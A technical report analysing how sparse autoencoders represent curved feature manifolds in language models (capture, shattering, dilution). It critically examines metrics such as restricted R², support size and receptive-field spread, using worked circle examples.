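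Dalili and Mahdavi prove how quickly the number of latents must grow when the budget is too small. If at most *k* latents may fire for a concept, with *k* below *e*, and the worst error must not exceed ε, the dictionary needs at least

*C* × (*t*/ε)^((*e* − *k*)/*k*)

latents for that concept, where *C* depends on *e*, *k* and the size of the region to cover. (They call *e* the intrinsic dimension.) The reason is geometric. Any *k* directions can reconstruct only a thin band of the sphere to within ε, and the dictionary needs enough combinations of latents for the bands to cover the whole region. Once *k* reaches *e*, the *e* basis latents are enough for perfect reconstruction with signed coefficients.

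Halving the permitted error has very different costs in different cases:

| *e* | Latents that may fire, *k* | Growth in the minimum number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 1 | 32 times |

The bound assumes that the concept fills at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle meets this condition because it is the whole sphere of a two-dimensional space, but a curve in six dimensions doesn't. The character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one parameter, so halving the error with single latents would roughly double the number of tiles rather than multiply it by 32. Many of the manifolds found so far in language models are curves, so the number of tiles probably grows much more slowly with *e* in practice than the theorem suggests.

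Tiling is also optimal for the similarity-preserving networks of Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues, but Fel and colleagues point out that this result covers a single manifold. It doesn't address sums of several manifolds, where a shared budget matters.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the sparse-reconstruction objective can favour splitting one concept or merging several, even when each concept lies along a single ray, as in the linear representation hypothesis, rather than on a curved manifold. This can happen even with unlimited data. Finding several latents for one concept is therefore not enough to show that the concept is curved.

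### Common manifolds at the expense of rare concepts

A latent that tiles a manifold is not available for another concept. Michaud and colleagues study this trade-off with a model in which an SAE has *N* latents to divide among concepts. They assume that each latent responds to only one concept, that its decoder direction lies in that concept's subspace, and that the subspaces of different concepts are perpendicular. The average loss is then a sum over concepts:

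loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here *pᵢ* is how often concept *i* appears, *nᵢ* is the number of latents assigned to it, and *Lᵢ* is its loss with that many latents. The concepts are numbered from most common to rarest, and *pᵢ* is assumed to be proportional to i^(−(1+α)). With α = 0.5, the 100th concept appears one-thousandth as often as the first.

If each concept is either present or absent, one latent reconstructs it and a second adds nothing. The best allocation for a dictionary of *N* latents gives one to each of the *N* most common concepts, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of concepts it contains.

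A manifold's loss can keep falling as it gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues model this loss as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents and a small β means the loss falls slowly. At β = 0.05, doubling the number of latents lowers the manifold's loss by 3.4%, whether from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million. Adding latents to a very common manifold can therefore reduce the average loss more than using them for rare concepts.

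When every concept has this kind of loss curve, the best allocation makes the benefit of one more latent equal for all concepts. This gives

nᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the allocation falls slowly from common to rare concepts, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is less than α, the allocation falls so steeply that the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary is, and the number of concepts found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as large increases the number of concepts found about fivefold, and the most common manifold takes about a third of the latents.

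One manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.5 in which the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept was simply present or absent. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, so about 97 million latents went to the one manifold. A short calculation gives a similar figure. If the manifold has n latents, the benefit of adding another is βn^(−(1+β)). The SAE should stop adding them when this benefit falls to the frequency of the next undiscovered concept divided by the manifold's frequency. For the 3 millionth concept, that ratio is about one in five billion. At β = 0.05, the benefit falls to that level when the manifold has about 100 million latents.

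The values of α and β in real networks are very uncertain. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in the model, the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. Latent frequencies may also differ from concept frequencies, especially if some latents tile manifolds.

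An even more speculative estimate, based on the rate at which language models improve with size, would put α between 0.07 and 0.34. These values are also above 0.05, but the lowest is so close that a small change in either estimate could reverse the conclusion.

### Variation in strength can stop the tiling

The best evidence against runaway tiling comes from the same study. All points on a hollow sphere are the same distance from the origin. When Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early, at about two latents per dimension, with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. They consider this setting more realistic because distance from the origin can represent how strongly a concept is present, and they note that Engels and colleagues saw such variation in language models. If the loss levels off this early, β is effectively infinite and the extra latents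 go to other concepts.

The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent fires when its score exceeds a threshold. For a point at distance *r* from the origin and at an angle *t* from the latent's encoder direction, the condition has the form

*r* cos *t* > threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, the latent fires within 60° of its direction when *r* = 1, within 75.5° when *r* = 2, and never when *r* = 0.5. A latent with a narrow arc therefore cannot keep the same arc at every strength. A latent with a threshold of 0 can, but its arc is always half the circle, as in code (a). Adding more latents of this kind doesn't reduce the penalty. If they are evenly spaced in opposite pairs and reconstruct the circle exactly, their average total activation stays at 1.27. That would make the loss level off at four latents on a circle, or two per dimension.

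On this explanation, the L1 objective still favours more directions when strength varies, but the trained encoder cannot use them. Dalili and Mahdavi's calculation supports this, because an extra direction improves the objective at every radius above λ√*e* if each input gets its best code. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* likewise separates what the objective favours from what an encoder with a single ReLU can represent.

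TopK SAEs may behave differently. Ignoring biases, doubling an activation doubles every latent's score, so the same latents stay highest, and a latent can respond to the same narrow arc however strong the activation is. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK in these experiments, while Bhalla and colleagues used only TopK SAEs in their synthetic benchmark. The early levelling off is therefore good evidence about ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but weak evidence that TopK SAEs avoid tiling.

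Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of heavy tiling in trained SAEs. If thousands of latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, many decoder directions would be almost identical to their nearest neighbours. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than they would be among random directions, but few were extremely close. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. In the one SAE they examined, each of these latents had a neighbour that never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling a manifold together. An SAE for the image model InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but some may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

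This makes it unlikely that the Gemma SAEs spend most of their latents on a few simple manifolds. It is much weaker evidence about tiling on a smaller scale, because latents evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine above 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 latents. In code (b), which shatters the circle into eight arcs, the cosine between neighbours is 0.71.

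## Restricted R²: how much a few latents reconstruct

Restricted R² measures how much of a manifold a few latents reconstruct when all the others are set to zero. Bhalla and colleagues use it as a more direct test of capture than decoder directions, which are ambiguous on their own. Two latents at right angles could be the axes of a captured circle or two distant tiles of a shattered one. Calculating restricted R² requires the manifold's own contribution to each activation, so they first applied it to synthetic data, where they knew that contribution exactly.

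### The six steps

Their synthetic benchmark contains 48 manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input is the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus negligible noise. A given manifold is therefore active in one input out of twelve, or about 83,000 of the million test inputs. To score one manifold in one trained SAE, the researchers take six steps:

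1. They encode every test input with the SAE. Each input still contains all four of its manifolds.
2. They keep the inputs in which the chosen manifold is active, together with the point *m* that it contributed to each.
3. They pick *n* latents, one at a time. Each pick is the latent whose decoder direction explains the most remaining variance in the points *m*. Before the next pick, they subtract the part of each point that lies along the chosen direction.
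4. They set the activations of all other latents to zero.
5. They decode what remains, which gives a partial reconstruction *m̂*, the sum of *zᵢdᵢ* over the *n* chosen latents.
6. They compare *m̂* with *m* across all the inputs from step 2:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖m − m̂‖²) / (sum of ‖m − m̄‖²)

Here *m̄* is the average of the points *m*. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and reconstructing every point as *m̄* scores 0. Every manifold in the benchmark is centred on the origin, so *n* latents that never fire also score 0.

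The most important value is R² at *n* = *e*, the manifold's embedding dimension. According to Bhalla and colleagues, an R² near 1 there indicates compact capture, since *e* latents then reconstruct almost the whole manifold. They also report R² for up to two latents more or fewer than *e*, which for a circle means one to four latents.

Because R² is an average, a high score does not guarantee capture in the formal sense. For example, a group of latents would still score 0.97 if it reconstructed a circle perfectly except for a 10° stretch where none of the latents fired.

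Step 3 depends only on the decoder directions, while steps 4 and 5 use the activations that the SAE actually produces. Bhalla and colleagues chose this combination to test whether *n* directions span the manifold's subspace given the SAE's own activations. Using the SAE's own activations matters because if one instead refitted the activations of the chosen latents and allowed negative values, any two perpendicular latents in the circle's plane would score 1, even if each fired on only a small arc.

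### Worked values for the circle

The three codes from earlier in the report are simple enough to score by hand. The values here are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments. They assume a circle of radius 1 with no other manifold present, so R² is 1 minus the average squared error.

Code (b) shatters the circle into eight arcs. Its average squared error is 0.05, so all eight latents together score 0.95. No two latents fire together, so each contributes an eighth of the total, about 0.12, and any two score 0.24. For example, the 0° and 90° latents alone don't reconstruct a point at 30°, because only the 45° latent fires for it.

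Code (a), with latents along the positive and negative axes, reconstructs the same point exactly from its 0° and 90° latents. Over the whole circle, these two latents have a restricted R² of 0.5, as already calculated for two latents at right angles. Each of the four latents contributes 0.25, so all four together have a restricted R² of 1.

For code (c), suppose all five active latents have an activation of 0.21 at every point. A single latent then scores 0.07, and two perpendicular latents score 0.15. The table gives the scores when the kept latents are evenly spaced, or perpendicular if there are two.

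| Latents kept | (a) capture, 4 latents | (b) shattering, 8 latents | (c) dilution, 24 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 8 | – | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.74 |
| 24 | – | – | 0.99 |

Non-negative activations keep the score of any two latents below 0.75 on a centred circle, so none of the codes comes close to 1 at *n* = 2, even though code (a) reconstructs the circle perfectly with its four latents. The same problem appears in higher dimensions. A code with two opposite latents per axis reconstructs a sphere perfectly with all six latents, but scores only 0.5 with one latent per axis. For such codes, the score at *n* = 2*e* is a fairer test of capture. Bhalla and colleagues' range stops at *e* + 2, which is enough for a circle but one latent short for a sphere.

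### What the shape of the curve shows

Plotting the score against *n* is more informative than reporting it at a single *n*. In a captured code, the curve reaches its final level within about *e* latents, or 2*e* if the code needs opposite pairs. In a shattered code with equal tiles, the curve rises in a straight line until every tile is included, because each new latent covers a stretch the others miss.

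The curve for a diluted code also rises for a long time, but it flattens as latents are added. Half of the latents in code (b) give half of the final score, whereas half of those in code (c) give 0.74 out of 0.99. With every second latent missing from code (c), each point still gets roughly half of its reconstruction. The error is then about half the radius, which leaves only about a quarter of the variance unexplained. The later latents mainly complete reconstructions that the earlier ones began.

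This difference disappears at *n* = *e*. A circle shattered into 13 equal arcs scores 0.15 with two latents, the same as code (c). With 24 arcs it scores 0.08, so code (c) scores between a coarsely shattered circle and a finely shattered one. A low score at *n* = *e* can therefore come from either form of tiling, and telling them apart requires more of the curve or a different measure. The bend is not conclusive either, because a shattered code with unequal tiles would also produce one if the largest tiles came first.

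A shape can be spread over many more latents than in these examples. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted dictionaries of 256 latents to a single circle, sphere or helix in 64 dimensions and found each shape spread over tens to hundreds of nearly identical directions. If 100 equal tiles covered a circle, two of them would have a restricted R² of only 0.02, and a plot that stopped at four latents would reach only 0.04.

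### Choosing latents by direction

The greedy selection in step 3 can give a misleading curve even when the SAE's code is simple. The problems described here follow from the steps, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test how often they occur.

Every direction in the plane of a centred circle explains exactly half of the circle's variance, so small irregularities in the sample decide the first pick. After the subtraction, the remaining variance lies along a single line, and a latent perpendicular to the first explains all of it. In code (b), these two picks account for 100% of the variance by the standard of step 3 but score 0.24 in step 6.

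After two perpendicular picks nothing remains to explain, so every other latent in the dictionary ties at zero. The third and fourth picks could equally be other tiles of the circle or latents for unrelated manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues' dictionaries have 512 latents, so an arbitrary pick would usually be unrelated. In a trained SAE the directions are never perfectly aligned, so the later picks would depend on the small remainder left by the first two.

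This is a particular problem for code (a). Once the 0° and 90° latents have been selected, adding those at 180° and 270° doesn't improve the selection score, because opposite directions span the same line. But a non-negative code needs those latents to reconstruct the rest of the circle. The curve could stay at 0.5 from two latents onwards even though the SAE reconstructs the circle perfectly with four. A plateau in the greedy curve therefore doesn't prove that the remaining geometry lies in many other latents.

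A latent's direction can also fit the manifold well even if the latent rarely or never fires, like the silent near-duplicates that Michaud and colleagues found in a Gemma Scope SAE. If code (a) had a silent duplicate of its 0° latent and the selection included the duplicate, the score for two latents would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. This is less likely in the synthetic benchmark because Bhalla and colleagues trained its SAEs with an extra loss term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The term does not prevent a latent from firing mostly for other manifolds.

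One remedy would be to use the SAE's activations to choose each latent by how much it raises R² itself. On code (a), this would select all four latents. Fel and colleagues use the same formula to score groups of directions, and they choose the group whose firing best predicts that the manifold is present.

### Interference from other manifolds

The inputs contain several manifolds, but the target in step 6 contains only one. If a chosen latent also responds to another manifold, the extra activation counts as error. Suppose an SAE uses code (a), but something else in the input always adds 0.5 to the activation of the 0° latent. The pair at 0° and 90° then scores −0.07 instead of 0.5, which is worse than guessing the circle's centre every time. All four latents together score 0.75.

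Adding a latent can therefore lower the score, so the curve does not have to rise with *n*. This is partly an advantage, because the score penalizes latents that help reconstruct several manifolds and are therefore poor indicators of any one of them. But a low score could come from interference in an otherwise compact code as easily as from tiling.

The manifolds in an input also share its sparsity budget. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with *K* from 3 to 25 on inputs that each contain four manifolds. When *K* = 3 and each active latent serves only one manifold, at least one manifold in each input gets no latent. On average, a manifold would then be missing from at least a quarter of the reconstructions that should include it. This would limit the average R² to at most 0.75, even if the SAE reconstructed each manifold perfectly the rest of the time and the researchers kept every latent.

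### Applying it to a language model

Nobody knows the true contribution of a temperature or a year to an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues write that they applied the same protocol to this model, again greedily choosing the latents that explain the most remaining variance. But they do not say what they used as the target in place of *m*, or how they removed the effect of the rest of the sentence from the activation. Either choice could change the score considerably.

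If the target were the whole activation, the words around the concept would dominate the error. Suppose these words are the same in every prompt and add a constant vector of length 5 to a circle of radius 1. Latents that reconstruct the circle perfectly would still leave an error of length 5 at every point, giving an R² of −24.

Subtracting the average from both the activations and the partial reconstructions would remove this constant, but it would also change the scores for the simple codes. The score would rise from 0.5 to 0.70 for the pair from code (a), because part of that pair's error is a constant shift, but only from 0.24 to 0.27 for the pair from code (b). Scores computed this way are therefore not directly comparable with those from the synthetic benchmark.

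How much else varies depends on the prompts. The 150 temperature prompts all have the form "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", so almost everything except the temperature stays fixed. In the 420 prompts for days, the time also varies. The sentence-length test uses 5,000 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text, and their subject and wording can differ completely. If length accounted for a tenth of the variance in those activations, latents that captured length perfectly but nothing else would score only 0.1 against the whole activation.

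Averaging the activations for each value of the concept would remove much of this variation, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another option would be to keep only the directions in which the activations vary most. For their steering experiments, Bhalla and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 90% of the variance. Either method would only estimate the manifold, so latents could score lower for not matching errors in the estimate.

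In a real model, the embedding dimension *e* is also an estimate. Temperature looks like a line in a plot, which suggests *e* = 1, but a slight bend into a second or third direction would raise *e*. Gurnee and colleagues found six dimensions for the character count using a threshold of 95% of the variation, and a stricter threshold could require more. It is therefore safer to look at how quickly the curve approaches its own final level than to rely on the score at one value of *n*. A curve that was still rising at 50 latents would be hard to reconcile with compact capture of a two- or three-dimensional shape, unless the target contained a lot of other variation.

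### Why ordinary variance explained is not enough

Researchers usually judge an SAE's reconstructions by the share of variance explained across whole activations, with every latent available. On the circle, that share is 1 for capture, 0.95 for the shattered code and 0.99 for the diluted one. Bhalla and colleagues note more generally that both forms of tiling are consistent with low reconstruction error.

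This figure varied little across their own SAEs. For TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 0.852 at *K* = 64, 0.861 at *K* = 128 and 0.862 at *K* = 256. Quadrupling *K* barely changed the overall reconstruction, though it could change how an SAE divides up a manifold.

An average over whole activations can also hide the complete loss of one concept. Each of the 48 manifolds in the synthetic benchmark contributes about 2% of the total variance, so an SAE that failed to reconstruct one of them but reconstructed the rest perfectly would still explain about 98%.

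Overall reconstruction is still useful for checking how much information an SAE preserves. Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Recognising and outlining objects hardly suffered until R² fell below about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. But when they compared ways of decomposing the activations, reconstruction improved whenever they enlarged the dictionary, allowed more active units or gave each unit more directions. They concluded that reconstruction alone could not rank the methods.

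Plotting reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, does not solve this. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that these plots are not enough to judge how well SAEs extract concepts, because each design makes its own assumptions about how concepts are structured. *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests applied to more than 200 SAEs, similarly found that SAEs that improve on the usual proxy measures do not reliably perform better in practice.

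Ordinary variance explained and restricted R² can move in opposite directions. Increasing the number of tiles on a circle from eight to 24 raises variance explained from 0.95 to 0.99 but lowers restricted R² for two latents from 0.24 to 0.08. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that finer splitting can also lower an SAE's training loss, so a researcher who selects SAEs by loss or reconstruction could favour those that tile most finely.

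## Support size and receptive-field spread: how many latents respond, and how widely

Shattering and dilution both give a low restricted R² when only *e* latents are kept. They differ in where the latents fire, which Bhalla and colleagues measure in two ways. Support size is the number of latents that respond to a manifold. Receptive-field spread is based on the distances between the points that activate a single latent. Neither measure accounts for how well the latents reconstruct the manifold.

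### Which latents count

To find a manifold's support size, Bhalla and colleagues take the inputs in which it is active, about 83,000 in their synthetic benchmark, and filter the latents in three steps:

1. For each latent, they find the 10th percentile of its non-zero activations and discard every activation below that value.
2. They drop any latent that now fires on fewer than 10% of the manifold's points.
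3. They also drop any latent that fires on fewer than 30 points.

The support size is the number of latents that remain. If the percentile in step 1 is computed from the manifold's own points, each latent loses a tenth of its activations before step 2, so it must fire on at least 11.1% of the points to count. Each latent fires on 50% of the circle in code (a), 12.5% in code (b) (11.25% after step 1) and 21% in code (c). All of them therefore count, and the support sizes are 4 for code (a), 8 for code (b) and 24 for code (c).

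Step 1 is meant to remove near-zero activations, such as numerical noise. But the cut-off is relative to each latent's own activations, so a latent whose activation never exceeds 0.001 still keeps nine-tenths of its activations and counts as much as a latent that supplies most of the reconstruction. This matters most when *K* is large enough to let tiny activations through. A cut-off based on the manifold's size, such as 1% of a circle's radius, would exclude such weak latents.

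The minimum of 30 points has no effect in the benchmark, where 10% of a manifold's points is more than 8,000. It would matter for the prompts that Bhalla and colleagues wrote for Llama 3.1 8B, which cover 99 ages, 150 temperatures and 199 years. Thirty prompts are about 30% of the ages, 20% of the temperatures and 15% of the years. If ten latents divided the ages evenly, each would fire on about ten prompts, and none would be counted.

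Bhalla and colleagues define these rules for the synthetic benchmark. For Llama, they instead use "support size" to mean the number of latents kept when calculating restricted R².

### Why 10% suits the benchmark

When a benchmark input's four manifolds include a particular circle, the other three come from the remaining 47, so each of those 47 is present 3/47 of the time, or 6.4%. A latent that fires only for one of those other manifolds can fire on at most 6.4% of the circle's points, so the 10% threshold excludes it, but a 5% threshold might not.

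This margin depends on the benchmark's settings. If each input contained eight manifolds instead of four, any other manifold would be present 14.9% of the time, and its latents could pass.

The threshold also admits some latents that several manifolds share. A latent that fires whenever either of two other manifolds is present fires on 12.5% of the circle's points, or 11.2% after step 1, and would count towards the support of all 48 manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues report that latents are broadly shared when *K* is low, so support sizes at low *K* may include latents that carry no information about the manifold being measured.

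Real concepts have no such margin, because related concepts tend to appear together. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined three example groups of latents, for sports, clinical studies and family, in 512 documents. Latents from the same group fired near each other far more often than chance, while latents from different groups rarely did. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) found that most latents are independent but a small fraction form clusters that fire together more than expected. Co-occurrence is therefore likely to distort support size much more for some concepts than for others. For example, if 15% of sentences about temperature also mention a season, latents for seasons could be counted in temperature's support.

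Fixed prompts make this worse. Every temperature prompt contains the words "degrees Fahrenheit", so a latent for weather or for units of measurement could fire on all 150. The 420 prompts for days also include a time, so a latent for mornings could fire on a large share of them regardless of the day.

Some latents would pass the threshold for almost any concept. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they defined using the same threshold, as those that fire on more than 10% of all tokens. SAEs contain many that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others its part of speech. When the researchers removed the dense latents' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense latents. This suggests that dense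 latents reflect something in the language model itself, so better SAE training would probably not remove them.

### A ceiling on the count

The 10% threshold also limits how large the support size can be. Suppose that *A* latents are active at a point on average. Adding up the share of points on which each latent fires gives *A*, because every active latent at every point contributes once to the total. Each latent in the support contributes at least 0.1, so

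support size ≤ 10 × *A*

Step 1 lowers the limit further, to about 9*A*. In a perfectly shattered code, one latent is active at each point, so *A* = 1 and the limit is about nine latents.

If a circle is shattered into twenty equal, disjoint tiles, with one latent per tile, each latent fires on 5% of the points. None reaches the threshold, so the support size is 0, the same as if no latents responded to the circle. As the circle is divided more finely, the support size rises with the number of tiles up to nine and then drops to zero.

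Real tiles are unlikely to be equal in size. Goodfire reports that the latents it examined correspond to regions of different sizes. When regions differ in this way, the support size counts only the large ones. For example, a manifold with three latents that each cover 20% of it and eight that each cover 5% would have a support size of 3.

The ceiling also rises with *K*. If the four manifolds in an input share the *K* active latents equally, each has *K*/4, and its own latents can contribute at most 2.5*K* to its support. Over the range of *K* that Bhalla and colleagues tested, this ceiling rises from 7 at *K* = 3 to 62 at *K* = 25. Support size could therefore grow with *K* partly because the ceiling does, and a small value at low *K* doesn't show that few latents respond to the manifold.

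Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold below 6.4% also admits latents of other manifolds. A better test would compare how often a latent fires when the manifold is present and when it is absent. In the benchmark, a latent that covers a twentieth of the circle fires on 5% of inputs with the circle and none without it. A latent that fires throughout another manifold fires on 6.4% of inputs with the circle and 8.5% without it, because four of the other 47 manifolds are active when the circle is absent, instead of three. The comparison easily separates the two latents, even though the second fires more often when the circle is present.

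In a language model, the same comparison would remove a dense latent that fires equally often on all text, but not a latent for the word "Fahrenheit", which fires on every temperature prompt and rarely elsewhere. Removing the "Fahrenheit" latent would also require checking whether its activation changes with the temperature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a starting point for testing such corrections, because it generates synthetic concepts that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. But each of its concepts is a single direction, so a test of support size would need to add manifolds.

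Another measure is the number of units needed for a good reconstruction. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) uses it for dictionaries whose units are small groups of directions, counting the groups needed to reach an R² above 0.8. The pattern of counts was similar whether the synthetic concepts occurred independently or tended to appear together.

The same count works for single latents. Code (a) needs four latents and code (b) needs seven. A circle shattered into 24 equal arcs needs 20, although its support size is 0. The count has no firing threshold, so it includes fine tiles, but it depends on the choice of 0.8 and on knowing the manifold's true contribution to each activation.

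### How spread measures width

For each latent in the support, Bhalla and colleagues take the points on the manifold where the latent fires, again after discarding its weakest activations, and calculate the average straight-line distance between pairs of these points. They take the median of these averages over all latents in the support and divide it by the average distance between pairs of points on the whole manifold, estimated from up to 2,000 points. They describe the result as ranging from 0, when each latent fires on a tight cluster, to 1, when each fires uniformly across the manifold.

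The value for a latent that fires on a single arc of a circle is easy to derive. Let the circle have radius 1 and the arc an angle of *w* radians. For two random points on the arc, the angle *s* between them has probability density 2(*w* − *s*)/*w*², so small separations are more common than large ones. The straight-line distance between the points is 2 sin(*s*/2). Averaging this distance over all values of *s* gives

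mean distance = 8(*w* − 2 sin(*w*/2)) / *w*²

For the whole circle, *w* = 2π and the mean distance is 4/π, or about 1.27. Dividing by this number gives the spread.

| Share of the circle | Angle | Mean distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 15° | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1/8 | 45° | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 5/24 | 75° | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 1/4 | 90° | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 180° | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 3/4 | 270° | 1.19 | 0.93 |
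| All | 360° | 1.27 | 1.00 |

Each latent in code (b) covers an eighth of the circle and has a spread of 0.20. In code (a), each covers half the circle and has a spread of 0.73. Discarding the weakest activations lowers that spread to 0.67, because they lie at the ends of each arc. The spread therefore doesn't have to be 1 when latents with non-negative activations capture a feature.

A captured manifold's score also depends on its shape. A line segment centred on the origin needs one latent for each half. The average distance between two points on a segment is a third of its length, so each half has a spread of 0.5. In real SAEs, Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, form pairs with nearly opposite directions. They interpret each pair as representing a single line.

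The score for a captured manifold approaches 1 if the manifold is far enough from the origin that the same latents fire everywhere on it, as they nearly do for the circle centred at (1, 1). The benchmark's manifolds are all centred on the origin, so a score of 1 is the wrong standard for capture there.

### Separate patches can look like wide coverage

A latent that fires in a few small, distant patches can have the same average distance between points as one that fires over a wide region. Suppose a latent fires on two tiny patches at opposite sides of a circle. Half of the pairs of points lie within one patch, almost 0 apart, and the other half lie across the circle, almost 2 apart. The average distance is 1, which gives a spread of 0.79, higher than the 0.73 for a latent in code (a), which covers a continuous half of the circle.

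The spread score soon approaches 1 as the number of patches increases. For *m* equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, *When Positivity Matters* (2026) gives a mean distance of (2/*m*) cot(π/(2*m*)). Four tiny patches therefore have a spread score of 0.95 and eight have 0.99, even if the latent is inactive almost everywhere between them.

The same paper includes a classical result that no arrangement of points on a circle or sphere has a larger mean distance than points spread evenly over it. The spread therefore cannot exceed 1 on those shapes, but it can on a line. If a latent fires only at the two ends of a line, half of the pairs of points where it fires are about the line's full length apart and the other half almost coincide. The mean distance is half the length, compared with a third for the whole line, so the spread is 1.5. If the patches where it fires are just large enough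 for the latent to enter the support, the spread is still about 1.45.

A filled disk has a similar problem. For radius 1, the largest possible mean distance is again 4/π, reached when the points are spread evenly around the rim. Points spread evenly over the whole disk are only 0.91 apart on average, so the spread could reach 1.41. Segments and flat disks make up 12 of the 48 manifolds in the benchmark, so the stated range of 0 to 1 does not hold for at least a quarter of them.

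Whether a latent can fire at both ends of a line depends on the activation rule. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot fire at both ends of a straight line and stay silent in the middle while everything else in the activation remains fixed. A TopK encoder allows it, because other latents can outscore it in the middle. Suppose *K* = 2 and position on the line runs from *t* = −1 to *t* = 1. Three latents have the following scores:

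- latent A: 1.5 + 2*t*
- latent B: 1.5 − 2*t*
- latent C: 1

Near the middle, A and B both score above 1, so C does not fire. When *t* is above 0.25 or below −0.25, either A or B drops below 1 and C takes its place. C therefore fires everywhere on the line except the middle quarter, which gives a spread of 1.13. This is relevant to the benchmark because all its SAEs use TopK.

Separate patches are easier to produce on a winding curve. A flat boundary can cut through every turn of a helix, leaving one piece of each turn on the side where the latent fires. This can happen under any of the three activation rules.

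Bhalla and colleagues found a case of separated patches in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the SAEs they trained contain latents for the last digit of a year, which fire on one year in ten. Over 199 years, such a latent would fire on about 20. If the years lay evenly along a straight line, its spread would be 1.00, the same as for a latent that fired equally on every year, even though that latent would give no information about the year and the digit latent identifies its last digit. The years in Llama lie on a helix, so the exact value would differ.

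The benchmark's rules would exclude this latent from the support because it fires on 20 prompts, fewer than the required 30. They would also exclude a latent for a single decade, which fires on about ten. The SAEs also contain latents that carry information about the decade, so the rules could miss both of the main ways these SAEs encode the year. A latent that responded to three neighbouring digits would fire on about 60 prompts and would count, with a spread close to 1.

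Straight-line distance can also make a region look too compact. The benchmark includes Swiss rolls, which are flat sheets rolled into a spiral. Points on adjacent layers can be close in space but far apart along the sheet. A latent that fires on neighbouring patches of two layers would therefore have a low spread, even though it covers two distant parts of the manifold. Measuring distance along the surface would correct this, but would not distinguish two separate patches from one wide region.

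The median spread can also be unstable when a support mixes narrow and wide latents. If three latents have a spread of 0.2 and two have a spread of 1, the median is 0.2. If one of the narrow latents drops below the 10% threshold and a wide one takes its place, the median jumps to 1. Showing every latent's spread would reveal the mixture. For a simple shape, a plot of each latent's arcs, like the one by Michaud and colleagues, is better still because it shows directly whether a latent responds on one patch or several.

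### Reading the two measures together

The table gives both measures for the circle codes. Discarding weak activations would lower some of the spreads slightly, but the table does not include this effect.

| Code | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of an offset circle, 2 latents | 2 | 1.00 |
| (a) capture, 4 latents | 4 | 0.73 |
| (b) shattering, 8 latents | 8 | 0.20 |
| (c) dilution, 24 latents | 24 | 0.34 |
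| Fine shattering, 24 latents | 0 | Undefined |

Capture combines a small support with a high spread, while coarse shattering has a larger support and a low spread. Dilution has a support far above *e*, but its spread can vary widely. If each of the 24 latents in code (c) fired on half of the circle instead of a fifth, the support size would stay at 24, but the spread would rise from 0.34 to 0.73, the same as for capture. Bhalla and colleagues describe individual latents as losing specificity when *K* is high, which would raise the spread. Support size therefore distinguishes dilution from capture better than spread does.

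The two measures are related. If every latent that fires is in the support, the support size multiplied by the average share of points on which a latent fires equals *A*, the average number of active latents. For a fixed *A*, a larger support means that each latent covers less of the manifold on average. With eight latents that each fire on one arc of the same length, the spread is 0.20 if one latent is active at each point and 0.73 if four are. Reporting *A* as well would help distinguish the two forms of tiling, since *A* is 1 in code (b) and 5 in code (c).

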